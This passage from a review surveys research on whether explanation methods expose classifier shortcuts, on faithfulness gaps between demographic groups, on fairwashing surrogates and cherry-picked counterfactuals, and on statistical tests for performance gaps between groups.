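| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious model. Its median rating was 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad or concept scores, compared with 4 among those who saw only predictions, but 3 is the middle of the scale. With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores rejected it. Concept scores may have helped more than heat maps because they come with a label such as "tag", whereas people have to spot the tag in a heat map themselves.

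Explanations are therefore more useful for confirming a suspected shortcut than for finding an unknown one. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible signal to explain images that contain it, and to compute the attribution for the class the signal would indicate. Because of the false alarms, even these results need to be checked against the model's behaviour.

Later tests also cover models that rely less heavily on the shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests its own concept-scoring method on networks trained with four different rates of a planted shortcut. As the networks relied more on the shortcut, their accuracy on clean images fell, and the scores for real concepts fell with it. The correlation was 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. None of the three versions of a rival method tracked this decline reliably on both datasets. However, lower scores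 for real concepts don't show what the network is using instead.

### Information that people do not see

An explanation may contain evidence of a shortcut that people cannot see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by using a classifier instead of a human observer. For each of several planted artefacts (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on the artefact and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind. It then had to identify whether an explanation from one of the remaining 60 networks came from a network with the shortcut, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

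With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was 99% to 100% accurate on 3dshapes, a set of simple rendered scenes, and 72% to 83% accurate on dSprites, a set of plain two-dimensional shapes. On 3dshapes it was at least 98% accurate even for images that lacked the artefact and belonged to an unrelated class, although people see nothing suspicious in those heat maps. Learning the shortcut apparently changed how the networks processed other images too.

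This result qualifies the finding that explanations fail to reveal unknown shortcuts. It shows that explanations can contain information about a shortcut, at least for simple images, but not how to extract it without already knowing the shortcut. The engineer would struggle to use this method because she has only one network and no labels. The classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled, and they trained a separate classifier for each artefact.

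Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures. In a simulation, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues had found that two random images have a similarity close to 0, so the problem may depend on the images. Still, the simulation result is a good reason to report the score for noise alongside the others.

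### Signals added after training

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) study false alarms in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*. They worry that explanation methods rationalise an output by crediting features that merely go along with it, which they call explanatory inversion. To test for this, they train a model without any shortcut and add a signal only at test time. For example, a network learns to tell circles from squares, and the researchers then put a bright pixel in the corner of every test image of a square. The network never learned to use the pixel, so an explanation should give it no credit.

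Their inversion score combines two quantities, R and F. R is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when someone alters that feature. F is the average effect of removing a feature, weighted by the features' attributions.

inversion = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

A score of 0 is ideal. On the shapes, the bright pixel raised the score from 0.46 to 0.63 for SHAP and from 0.44 to 0.54 for Integrated Gradients. The score rose for every tested combination of model and method on tables, images and text, though negligibly for LIME on text.

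The formula has a serious flaw, because it penalises attributions for changing with the output. If a model's output equals its only input, SHAP with a baseline of 0 correctly gives that input a score equal to its value. The attribution and the output always change together, so R is 1. If the input is 1, F is also 1, and the inversion score is 0.71 even though the explanation is perfect.

The tabular experiments provide better evidence, because the researchers knew which features mattered and could compare the attributions with them. After they added the false signal, agreement between the attributions and these features fell by 3.5 to 5.4 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, in all eight combinations of model and method. This drop is modest, and some of it may faithfully reflect the model's behaviour, since a model can react to an unusual input that it never learned to use.

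Tan and colleagues propose a remedy that changes each feature slightly without changing the prediction, then reduces the attributions that fluctuate most. The remedy lowered the inversion scores, often considerably, but reduced their rise due to the false signal by only 1.8 points on average. The rise became larger in four of the fifteen combinations.

### Searching for shortcuts across a whole dataset

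Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis) in 2019. It groups the heat maps of a whole dataset, which is easier than searching them one at a time. If a network recognises some horses by their shape and others by a copyright tag in the corner, the two sets of heat maps should form separate clusters. SpRAy links each map to the maps most like it, uses these links to give each map a few coordinates, and looks for clusters among the coordinates. A person then inspects the clusters and decides which ones reflect a shortcut.

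*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy and five repair methods under difficult conditions. Four of the five datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In one version of each, 98% of one class had the shortcut feature and 98% of the other class lacked it. In the other version, only one class was this unbalanced. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was slightly larger and kept its natural correlation between a follicle's size and its stage of growth.

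The table gives each network's accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut feature. Where there are two figures, the second is for the version with only one unbalanced class.

| Task | Shortcut | Labels from SpRAy | Before repair | After the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | Accurate in both versions | 51.1%, 68.1% | 94.5% (CFKD), 92.4% (RR-ClArC) |
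| Smiling faces | Boldness of a watermark | Poor in one version, unusable in the other | 51.3%, 59.4% | 79.6%, 86.6% (both CFKD) |
| Blond hair | Gender | Unusable in both versions | 72.7%, 76.2% | 79.1%, 87.2% (both CFKD) |
| Cancer in tissue images | Colour cast from the hospital | Incomplete in one version, mixed in the other | 55.3%, 75.4% | 81.3% (RR-ClArC), 81.8% (DFR) |
| Growth stage of follicles | Follicle size | Mixed | 72.5% | 83.9% (CFKD) |

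SpRAy was reliable only for the squares. In the smiling task, only 20% of the images that Delzer and Bender used it to label as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark belonged in that group. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they plotted the coordinates and drew the clusters by hand, after trying many settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same clusters. The appearance of the heat maps didn't help either, because easily interpreted maps of faces often produced poor clusters, while worse-looking maps of the squares produced good ones.

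Some of the failures may have revealed shortcuts that nobody had planted. In the tissue images, SpRAy picked out a few with a black bar across them, all from one class, and in the hair task it often grouped faces by background colour. The clusters don't prove that the networks relied on these features, and the researchers had no labels to check this. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that clustering includes no statistical test for a whole dataset. It proposes a test that divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares the rankings of different models.

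Four of the repair methods require labels showing which images have the shortcut feature. DFR retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from every group, and Group DRO retrains the whole network with more weight on the groups where it does badly. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the network's internal activity, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. Results were generally worse with labels from SpRAy than with the true labels. On the follicles, RR-ClArC's score fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the unrepaired network.

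CFKD, which Bender helped to develop, was best in six of the nine cases and needs no such labels. It edits each image just enough to change the network's decision, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the edit only made a watermark bolder, the correct answer hasn't changed, so the edited image goes into the training data with its original label. The expert has to know the task but doesn't have to suspect the shortcut in advance. In the study, however, a network trained on balanced data took the expert's place, and a hospital with this problem lacks such data. CFKD also didn't improve results on the second version of the tissue task. Small differences between the methods mean little, since the researchers trained one network per dataset version and often chose settings using two validation images from the smallest groups.

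These results support the common objection to planted tests that a tag or a bright square is simpler than most natural shortcuts. Gender in a photograph, for example, shows in hair, make-up, face shape and other features, so no single patch of the image contains it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that attributions can miss a network's sensitivity to geometric transformations, which also have no patch to highlight. The objection weakens the successes more than the failures, because a method that finds a planted tag may still miss a natural shortcut, but one that misses a simple planted signal is unlikely to do better with a complicated natural one.

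For text, *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to screen suspected shortcuts on real data using the classifier's errors. For example, if the word "festival" usually appears in positive film reviews, the test checks whether the classifier labels negative reviews as positive more often when they contain the word. Only words that show this pattern go on to a more demanding test with edited texts. Someone still has to supply the list of suspected words, but the screening needs no heat map.

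## Can an explanation be less faithful for some groups than for others?

A method that finds a shortcut in most cases may still miss it more often in one group than in another. Suppose the pneumonia classifier relies on the scanner's marker equally in both groups, but the heat maps highlight it in 90% of the marked X-rays from group A and only 50% of those from group B. An auditor comparing the maps would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the marker less in group B, when the difference comes entirely from the method. A difference in how faithful a method's explanations are between groups is called a faithfulness gap. Anyone using attributions to explain a performance gap has to consider this possibility first.

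### How large are the gaps?

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured gaps in the fidelity of surrogates to the models they imitate. They use two measures:

worst-group gap = overall fidelity − fidelity in the worst-served group

mean pairwise gap = average difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups, ignoring signs

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the model on 95% of group A and 75% of group B. The mean pairwise gap is 20 points, regardless of group size. If group B is a tenth of the population, overall fidelity is 93% and the worst-group gap is 18 points. If group B is half the population, overall fidelity is 85% and the worst-group gap is 10 points. The worst-group gap therefore measures how much someone relying on the average would overestimate fidelity for the worst-served group.

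The researchers trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets, with between 6,150 and 48,842 people. They explained individual predictions with LIME and SHAP, and whole models with two surrogates: a small decision tree and a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. These are the gaps for the neural networks, in percentage points of agreement:

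| Prediction | Groups | LIME, worst-group | LIME, pairwise | GAM, pairwise | Tree, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

LIME's average fidelity was above 85% throughout, so the average did little to reveal the larger gaps. For logistic regression, LIME's pairwise gaps were at most 2.4 points, probably because a linear surrogate can approximate a linear model well everywhere.

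The worst-served group can be the majority. On the income data, the worst-group gap is about a third of the pairwise gap for LIME, the GAM and the tree. With two groups, this means that the worse-served group makes up about two thirds of the people, which in this dataset is the men.

SHAP had no gap between groups when it used every feature. This follows from its definition, because SHAP's scores always add up to the model's output, so they reproduce the prediction for everyone. The absence of a gap doesn't show that SHAP credits the right features. When the researchers kept only some of the features, as people often do to make an explanation readable, SHAP had gaps too.

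Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, used measures that examine which features a method credits. For one, they held an explanation's top five features fixed, added a little noise to all the others and recorded how much the prediction changed. If the top five are the ones that matter, the prediction should change little. They also measured whether explanations stay the same when the input changes slightly, whether they do so on a second run, and how many features receive a notable score. They applied six methods to linear models and neural networks trained on data about credit, school performance and reoffending.

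Of the 162 combinations tested, 30 (18.5%) showed a significant difference between groups, compared with about eight expected by chance alone. SHAP, which had no gap in the earlier study, showed differences in 29.6% of its combinations, second only to Integrated Gradients (33.3%). Each test compared only five averages per group, so it could easily have missed real differences.

Some of these differences may not be faults. Dai and colleagues point out that a model may use more features for one group, in which case a faithful explanation should be longer for that group. A similar problem affects their test for logistic regression, which compares an explanation's top five features with the five largest weights in the model. In a linear model, SHAP and Integrated Gradients multiply each weight by the difference between the person's value and the baseline, so a feature with a large weight rightly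 gets little credit if the person's value is close to the baseline. If men and women typically have different values, their explanations will match the weights to different degrees, even if every explanation is correct.

Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated how fidelity gaps affect decisions. In the simulation, an admissions officer sees a model's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam, together with an explanation, and admits the applicants who seem likely to pass. The researchers kept average fidelity at 85% and varied the worst-group gap from 0 to 15 points. As this gap grew, the officer's accuracy differed more between male and female applicants. They estimate that unequal explanations could cause over 200 wrong decisions among the 60,000 or more people who apply to American law schools in a typical year. The simulation is only a rough illustration because they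 took the officer's chances of deciding correctly from user studies of a different task.

### What causes them?

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked for causes in the data. They simulated data for 20,000 people in two groups, changing one property of the data at a time, then trained models on the data and explained the models with LIME. The table shows the largest mean pairwise gap for each property. All of these gaps occurred with a neural network.

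| Property | What the researchers changed | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | One group's share of the training data, from 50% down to 5% | 1.6 points |
| Omitted variable | The influence of a feature that the model never sees | 1.6 points |
| Covariate shift | How much of one group's range of values is missing from the training data | 4.5 points |
| Concept shift | How differently the same feature predicts the outcome in the two groups | 27.6 points |

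The network's faithfulness gap was 27.6 points when it did not receive group membership as an input, and 5.9 points when it did. Logistic regression never had a gap above 0.6 points under concept shift, because it could not represent the difference between the groups. A small faithfulness gap can therefore mean that the model is too simple for the data.

These results suggest that collecting more data from a small group would do little to close the gap. This fits an earlier finding by Balagopalan and colleagues that training their decision trees on equal numbers from each group mostly didn't help. They had more success with LIME when they gave extra weight to the cases that a first fit got wrong, which reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets.

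Results on real data only partly matched the simulation. On the income dataset, Mhasawade and colleagues removed men with long working hours from the training data to create a covariate shift. They trained one version of the network with gender as an input and one without. As they restored the missing men, the gap shrank from 4.6 to 2.9 points for one version but grew from 0.5 to 2.9 for the other. Leaving out nationality narrowed the gap slightly, when it should have widened it. The simulation shows that these properties can cause gaps, but an auditor cannot use it to determine which of them caused a particular gap.

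Making the model fairer had mixed effects. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the bar exam network so that its predictions differed less between races. The decision tree's pairwise gap in agreement fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but its pairwise gap in AUROC rose from 5.8 to 7.0. On the intensive care data, they kept only ten features that revealed almost nothing about a patient's sex. This reduced the gaps in agreement to between 0 and 0.6 points, but the trees still had gaps of up to 6.6 points in AUROC.

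### Sentences that differ only in gender

Groups in real data differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell whether a gap comes from the data, the model or the explanation method. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of sentences that were identical except for words such as "she" and "he". In one dataset, GECO, the task is to identify the gender of a sentence or of its subject. In another, which the researchers generated with a language model, the task is to decide whether a sentence expresses a stereotype. They also had the models predict reoffending from a table of criminal records converted to text, which had no matched pairs.

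They fine-tuned five language models with at most about 355 million parameters each: BERT, TinyBERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa-large and FairBERTa, whose training data includes text with gendered words replaced by neutral ones. The six attribution methods were LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, and versions of the last two that multiply the scores by the input. Four of the seven metrics measure faithfulness: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the soft-masking version of each. Two measure how concentrated an explanation is on a few words, and one measures how much it changes when the input changes slightly.

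Each model was trained five times per dataset, and the scores of its explanations were compared between male and female inputs. Across 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, metric and training run, 72.4% showed a significant difference. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for an effect worth noticing. By this stricter standard, every method showed a difference in at least 49% of its combinations. The direction varied, so the results don't show that explanations are generally worse for one gender.

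Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models may have smaller gaps between groups, partly because RoBERTa-large had few gaps on the criminal records. However, their check of its predictions shows that it got every case in one class right and every case in the other wrong, so it apparently gave everyone the same answer. Explanations of a model that does this are unlikely to differ much between groups.

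To test whether biased training data caused the gaps, Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 from random starting weights on GECO alone. The two genders are perfectly balanced in this dataset, and only the gendered words distinguish them. More than 80% of the runs still showed significant differences. They conclude that the explanation methods themselves can contribute to the gaps.

This conclusion may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it for faithfulness, because a model trained on balanced data can still treat the genders differently. For example, a network could get every answer right by answering "female" if a sentence contains a female word and "male" otherwise. Suppose a perfect explanation highlights exactly the gendered words. Deleting "she" and "her" from a female sentence changes the answer to "male", so comprehensiveness is high. But deleting "he" and "his" from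 a male sentence leaves the answer at "male", so comprehensiveness is zero, and no other choice of words would score higher. This gap comes from the model and the metric, not the explanation method.

A milder form of the same problem affects any model that doesn't give each gender a 50% chance when the gendered words are removed. As Dhaini and colleagues note, the two sentences in a pair then become identical, so the model must give both the same probabilities. If it gives the correct gender a 100% chance for both originals but gives the shortened sentence a 70% chance of being female, the probability of the correct gender falls by 30 points for the female sentence and 70 points for the male one.

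Two of the study's results fit this account. For a given model, the faithfulness gaps often had the same direction whichever method produced the explanations. The researchers also take this as a sign that the model determines the direction. The soft-masking metrics showed significant differences in over 95% of runs on GECO, but in fewer than 20% on the stereotype sentences, where gender is not the answer. The account is probably incomplete, though, because ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency still differed in 71.5% of runs on the stereotype sentences.

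The evidence that the methods themselves cause gaps between groups is better for how concentrated the explanations are than for how faithful they are. When RoBERTa-large classified the GECO sentences, LIME and SHAP almost always gave more concentrated explanations for one gender, while the gradient methods seldom did. The model and the sentences were the same, so the choice of method must have made the difference. A fairer test of faithfulness would compare each explanation with the best possible one for the same sentence. In a short sentence, a tester can try deleting each pair of words to find the one whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. If deleting a method's top two words achieves 90% of that drop in female sentences but only 60% in male ones, the method is at fault.

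### Surrogates chosen to look fair

The gaps described so far are accidental, but a company can also choose a misleading explanation on purpose. Lakkaraju and Bastani's rules for bail decisions concealed which features a classifier used. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues study fairwashing, the use of surrogates that conceal how differently a model treats two groups.

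Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The lender builds a surrogate that copies the model, except that it refuses ten of the approved men and approves ten of the refused women. The surrogate approves 50 men and 50 women and still agrees with the model on 90% of applicants. Someone who saw only the surrogate and its 90% fidelity would probably conclude that the lender treats men and women alike.

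Aïvodji and colleagues search for such surrogates by maximising fidelity while keeping the surrogate's unfairness below a chosen limit. They tested this on four datasets with four types of model and four measures of unfairness, such as the difference in false-positive rates. Logistic regression surrogates that appeared less than half as unfair as the model had a fidelity of over 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 90% for credit default and 81% for reoffending. Surrogates built without a limit on unfairness had similar fidelity.

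Testing the surrogate on new people didn't expose the deception, because its fidelity and apparent fairness were about the same for them. Replacing the model often made little difference either. One surrogate agreed with its original neural network on 95% of the income cases, and with three other types of model on 93% to 95%. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the opportunity for deception by finding the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If the range is wide, an auditor can't infer much from a surrogate that looks fair.

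They also suggest, but do not test, that a deceptive surrogate may have low fidelity in particular subgroups. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe a detection method based on this idea in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. The method treats large differences in fidelity between groups as a sign of fairwashing, but they warn that any imperfect surrogate will have some differences. In the results above, honest surrogates for the bar exam network had pairwise gaps of more than 7 points, so a threshold low enough to catch deception could also flag many honest companies.

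The method can also miss a deceptive surrogate completely. In the lending example, the surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of men and 90% of women, so the fidelity gap is zero, but its errors run in opposite directions for the two groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate's gap in approval rates differs from the model's by the difference between the two groups' average signed errors. Here the surrogate's approval rate is 10 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women, so it conceals a gap of 20 points.

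Signed errors would therefore be a much better test than fidelity for this kind of unfairness. But to calculate them, an auditor needs the model's decisions for both groups, and she can use those decisions to measure the model's gap directly instead of inferring it from the surrogate.

### Deceptive models and selected counterfactuals

An explanation method can mislead if someone has designed the model to fool it. Hinns and colleagues recount that Slack and colleagues did this in 2020 by exploiting the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP create. Their models made biased decisions on real data, while both methods produced explanations that appeared unbiased. Such a model can use race to decide about real applicants and switch to a harmless rule when an input looks artificial. A test using pairs of realistic applications that differ only in race would be harder to evade, because the model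 would have no obvious way to tell them from real ones.

Hinns and colleagues study counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the decision. There are usually many to choose from. In their example, a lender tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender's stated policy was to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, so it should have given her the second explanation, which needs one change instead of two. The researchers call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best available by the criterion the provider adopted.

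One experiment tested how easily an auditor could detect a provider who secretly avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. It used a model that predicts income and a program that searches for counterfactuals at random. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, an auditor with the full code could see that some of the explanations were not the closest. When the provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, so many counterfactuals tied that the first ten cases revealed nothing, and only eight of the first 100 exposed the provider.

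An auditor who doesn't know the random seeds has an even harder task. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, one with the secret restriction and one without, and averaged each run over the same 500 people. In 25 pairs, the restricted run had fewer changes per explanation than the unrestricted one. The restriction should make explanations worse by requiring more changes, but the random search varied enough to hide this effect in those pairs.

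Access to all the code and seeds doesn't solve the problem either, because the auditor can check only the procedure that the provider discloses. The provider may have tried several criteria and disclosed the one that favours the explanation they wanted to give. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust standard, reproducible procedures more than attempts to detect cherry-picking afterwards. To prevent this selective choice of criteria, the provider would have to commit to one before seeing any explanations.

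## What does a performance gap between groups show by itself?

An auditor can compare error rates in two groups without an explanation method, so an unfaithful explanation can't distort the result. But the size of a gap is weak evidence of its cause, and some possible causes are not faults in the model.

### Rival causes

A shortcut can produce a gap, as the scanner's marker did in the pneumonia example, and so can a shortage of training data from one group. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Larrazabal and colleagues found chest X-ray classifiers did better on each sex when that sex made up more of the training data. But gaps between men and women remained when the numbers were equal, so there had to be another cause.

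The groups may also contain different kinds of patients. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) raises this objection to a study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, which found that chest X-ray classifiers more often declared sick patients from underserved groups healthy. In one of the datasets, CheXpert, the label "no finding" applied to 7–9% of women over 40, depending on race, and to 14–21% of women under 40.

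The study also used a single threshold for everyone. Suppose patients in group B score 0.1 higher than patients in group A with the same condition. A common threshold then flags more healthy people in group B. Separate thresholds would fix this, but they can also narrow a gap that has another cause. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tried separate thresholds on synthetic patient records, and the gap shrank in all 48 runs.

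Errors in the labels can create a gap or hide one. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients in each group are sick. The records are correct for group A but list 50 of group B's sick patients as healthy. A perfect classifier flags all 200 sick patients in each group, but its false-positive rate measured against the records is 0% in group A and 5.9% (50 of 850) in group B. A classifier that has learned to repeat the errors misses those 50 patients and appears perfect in both groups when measured against the same records. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever the test data come from the same source as the training data.

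Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, show that the damage from such errors depends on whether a network can recognise the group. For eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, they relabelled 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy, trained networks on the result, and tested them on correct labels. Accuracy never fell significantly where networks identified the group from the image with an AUROC below 0.9. A network that can't tell the groups apart has to treat them alike, so it benefits from the other group's correct labels. On chest X-rays, where networks could recognise age, race and sex with AUROCs above 0.9, performance was generally worse for the mislabelled group.

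The last cause is selection into the dataset. *CIPHER* (2026), which models the causes of gaps in chest X-ray classifiers, includes cases where both a patient's group and their disease affect whether their images are in the data. In a simulation from *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025), healthy people enter the dataset with a probability of 80%, but sick people enter with a probability of 50% in one group and 25% in the other. If one person from each group has a true risk of 50%, an ideal model that learned from this dataset and knew their groups would estimate their risks at 38% and 24%. Both estimates would appear accurate on test data selected in the same way.

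Software for identifying the cause of a performance gap can fail without warning. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to distinguish gaps caused by features that stand in for group membership from gaps caused by faulty labels. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of stand-in features, it missed all 48 gaps that such features had caused, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

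### Why the best predictor can perform unequally

Pfohl and colleagues consider the case where the data are representative, the labels are correct and the model is the best possible one for its inputs. They use causal graphs linking a person's features, the outcome and the group to describe six ways in which groups can differ. In all six, the best predictor can perform better in some groups than in others.

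In the graph for covariate shift, the features lead to the outcome. The groups differ in their features, but people with the same features have the same risk whatever their group. Suppose half of the people with a borderline blood test later fall ill. No predictor that uses only the test can be right about more than half of them on average. If borderline results are more common in group B, even the best predictor makes more mistakes there.

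In the graph for label shift, the disease produces the features. It is more common in one group, but sick patients look the same in both groups, and so do healthy ones. In the simulation of this case, half of one group is sick and a tenth of the other. A single measurement averages 1 in sick people and −1 in healthy people, with a standard deviation of 1. These settings are enough to calculate how the best predictor performs if it flags everyone whose risk is above 50% and the groups are the same size:

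| Best predictor | Measure | Group with 50% sick | Group with 10% sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the group | True-positive rate | 72% | 72% |
| | False-positive rate | 8% | 8% |
| | Accuracy | 82% | 90% |
| Knows the group | True-positive rate | 84% | 46% |
| | False-positive rate | 16% | 2% |
| | Accuracy | 84% | 93% |

Adding group membership as an input makes the predictor more accurate in both groups, but it opens a 38-point gap in the true-positive rate because the predictor now requires stronger evidence to flag someone from the group where the disease is rare. The first predictor, which lacks this input, has equal true-positive and false-positive rates across the groups, yet it overestimates risk in one group and underestimates it in the other. Whether these rates are equal therefore doesn't prove whether a model is sound or defective.

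A hospital might still reject the second predictor, because it misses more than half of the sick people in one group. Pfohl and colleagues assume that the goal is accurate prediction for every group, and they stress that this assumption must be justified separately. If missing a sick patient is worse than a false alarm, the hospital should lower the threshold, which would change all the rates in the table.

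### Comparing groups with the same mix of cases

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation to check whether a known difference between the groups accounts for a gap. The auditor chooses a control variable V, such as the difficulty of the case, and calculates for each group a:

T = (performance in group a) − (performance in the whole population, with each person weighted by P(a | V))

P(a | V) is the probability that someone with a given value of V belongs to group a. The weights give the whole population the same mix of V values as group a. If T is zero for every group, the groups' differences in V explain the performance gap.

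Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of easy healthy cases and 50% of hard ones in both groups. Hard cases make up 20% of group A and 60% of group B.

| Per 1,000 healthy patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases, 5% flagged | 40 of 800 | 20 of 400 |
| Hard cases, 50% flagged | 100 of 200 | 300 of 600 |
| False-positive rate | 14% | 32% |

The gap is 18 points. To match group B's mix, the auditor weights each easy case by 400/1,200 and each hard case by 600/800, the fractions of easy and hard cases that are in group B. The weighted population has 60% hard cases and a false-positive rate of 32%, the same as group B. Matching group A's mix gives a rate of 14%. T is zero both times, so no gap remains once the mix is the same.

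Even if weighting removes the gap, the classifier may still be at fault. The hard cases may be ambiguous to anyone, or the classifier may have learned them badly, and the weighted result is the same either way. Pfohl and colleagues warn that under covariate shift even a terrible model passes this check, as long as it doesn't use group membership. Weighting by the scanner's marker would also reduce the gap in the pneumonia example to zero, even though the marker is a shortcut. The method can identify a difference that accounts for the gap, but someone still has to judge whether the model should respond to that difference that way.

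The right control variable depends on the causal graph. For a model that doesn't use group membership, controlling for the features works under covariate shift, and controlling for the outcome works under label shift. On Californian census data, the features explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the task was to predict income than when it was to predict enrolment in public health insurance. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) also corrected for differences in age, race and disease by resampling their test sets, but this removed only part of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

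Reweighting of this kind is sometimes not enough, because the disease looks different in the two groups. Jones and Glocker give the example of clinics that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) points out that we then have no reason to expect the disease to be equally easy to detect in every group.

### Is the gap larger than chance?

All of this assumes that the gap is real. If the false-positive rates are p₁ and p₂ among n₁ and n₂ healthy patients, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is

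(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

If a model's false positive rates are 10% and 15% in two groups of 200 healthy patients each, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1.5 to 11.5 percentage points. The data are compatible with no gap, and also with a gap more than twice the 5 points observed.

An auditor can work out in advance how many patients she needs. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives a formula for comparing two averages, which also works for rates if p(1 − p) serves as the variance:

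n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. To detect a gap between false-positive rates of 10% and 15%, she needs about 683 healthy patients in each group. The slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 686. Detecting a gap between true-positive rates of 90% and 85% takes the same number of sick patients. If a tenth of patients are sick, she needs about 6,830 patients per group.

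Tests often miss performance gaps that affect small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports an experiment with a planted gap of 0.15, which the test detected in about 9% of runs when the affected group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a non-significant gap unresolved, and reporting the raw gap, its confidence interval, the group's size and the smallest gap the test could have detected.

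The AUROC has no such simple formula, so auditors often use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample from the test patients at random, with repeats allowed, recalculate the gap, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the gap varies. *One Size Fits None* (2025) used this method on a model that predicts deaths, and many of the intervals for smaller groups were wide. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that the bootstrap fails in very small groups. If a classifier flags none of a group's 10 healthy patients, every new sample also has a false-positive rate of zero, so the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, a formula that works better with small numbers, runs from 0% to 28% for the same 10 patients.

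Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real gaps, the chance of at least one is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25% here. The auditor then needs about 1,300 healthy patients per group instead of 683.

### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

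The relevant groups may not appear in the records. Hospitals record age and sex, but rarely whether an X-ray shows a pacemaker. Slice discovery methods look for such groups by searching for sets of similar cases on which a model does much worse.

*Domino* (2022) uses a separate network, trained to match images with captions, to represent similar images by similar lists of numbers. It then sorts the images into clusters, called slices, whose members look alike, have similar labels and get similar predictions from the classifier. Captions that fit a slice can describe it. The slices are often far from pure. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested Domino on a benchmark where the true slices are known. Of the ten images that fitted Domino's slice best, only 36% to 53% on average belonged to the true slice, depending on the type of slice. The paper's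 own method scored 47% to 61%.

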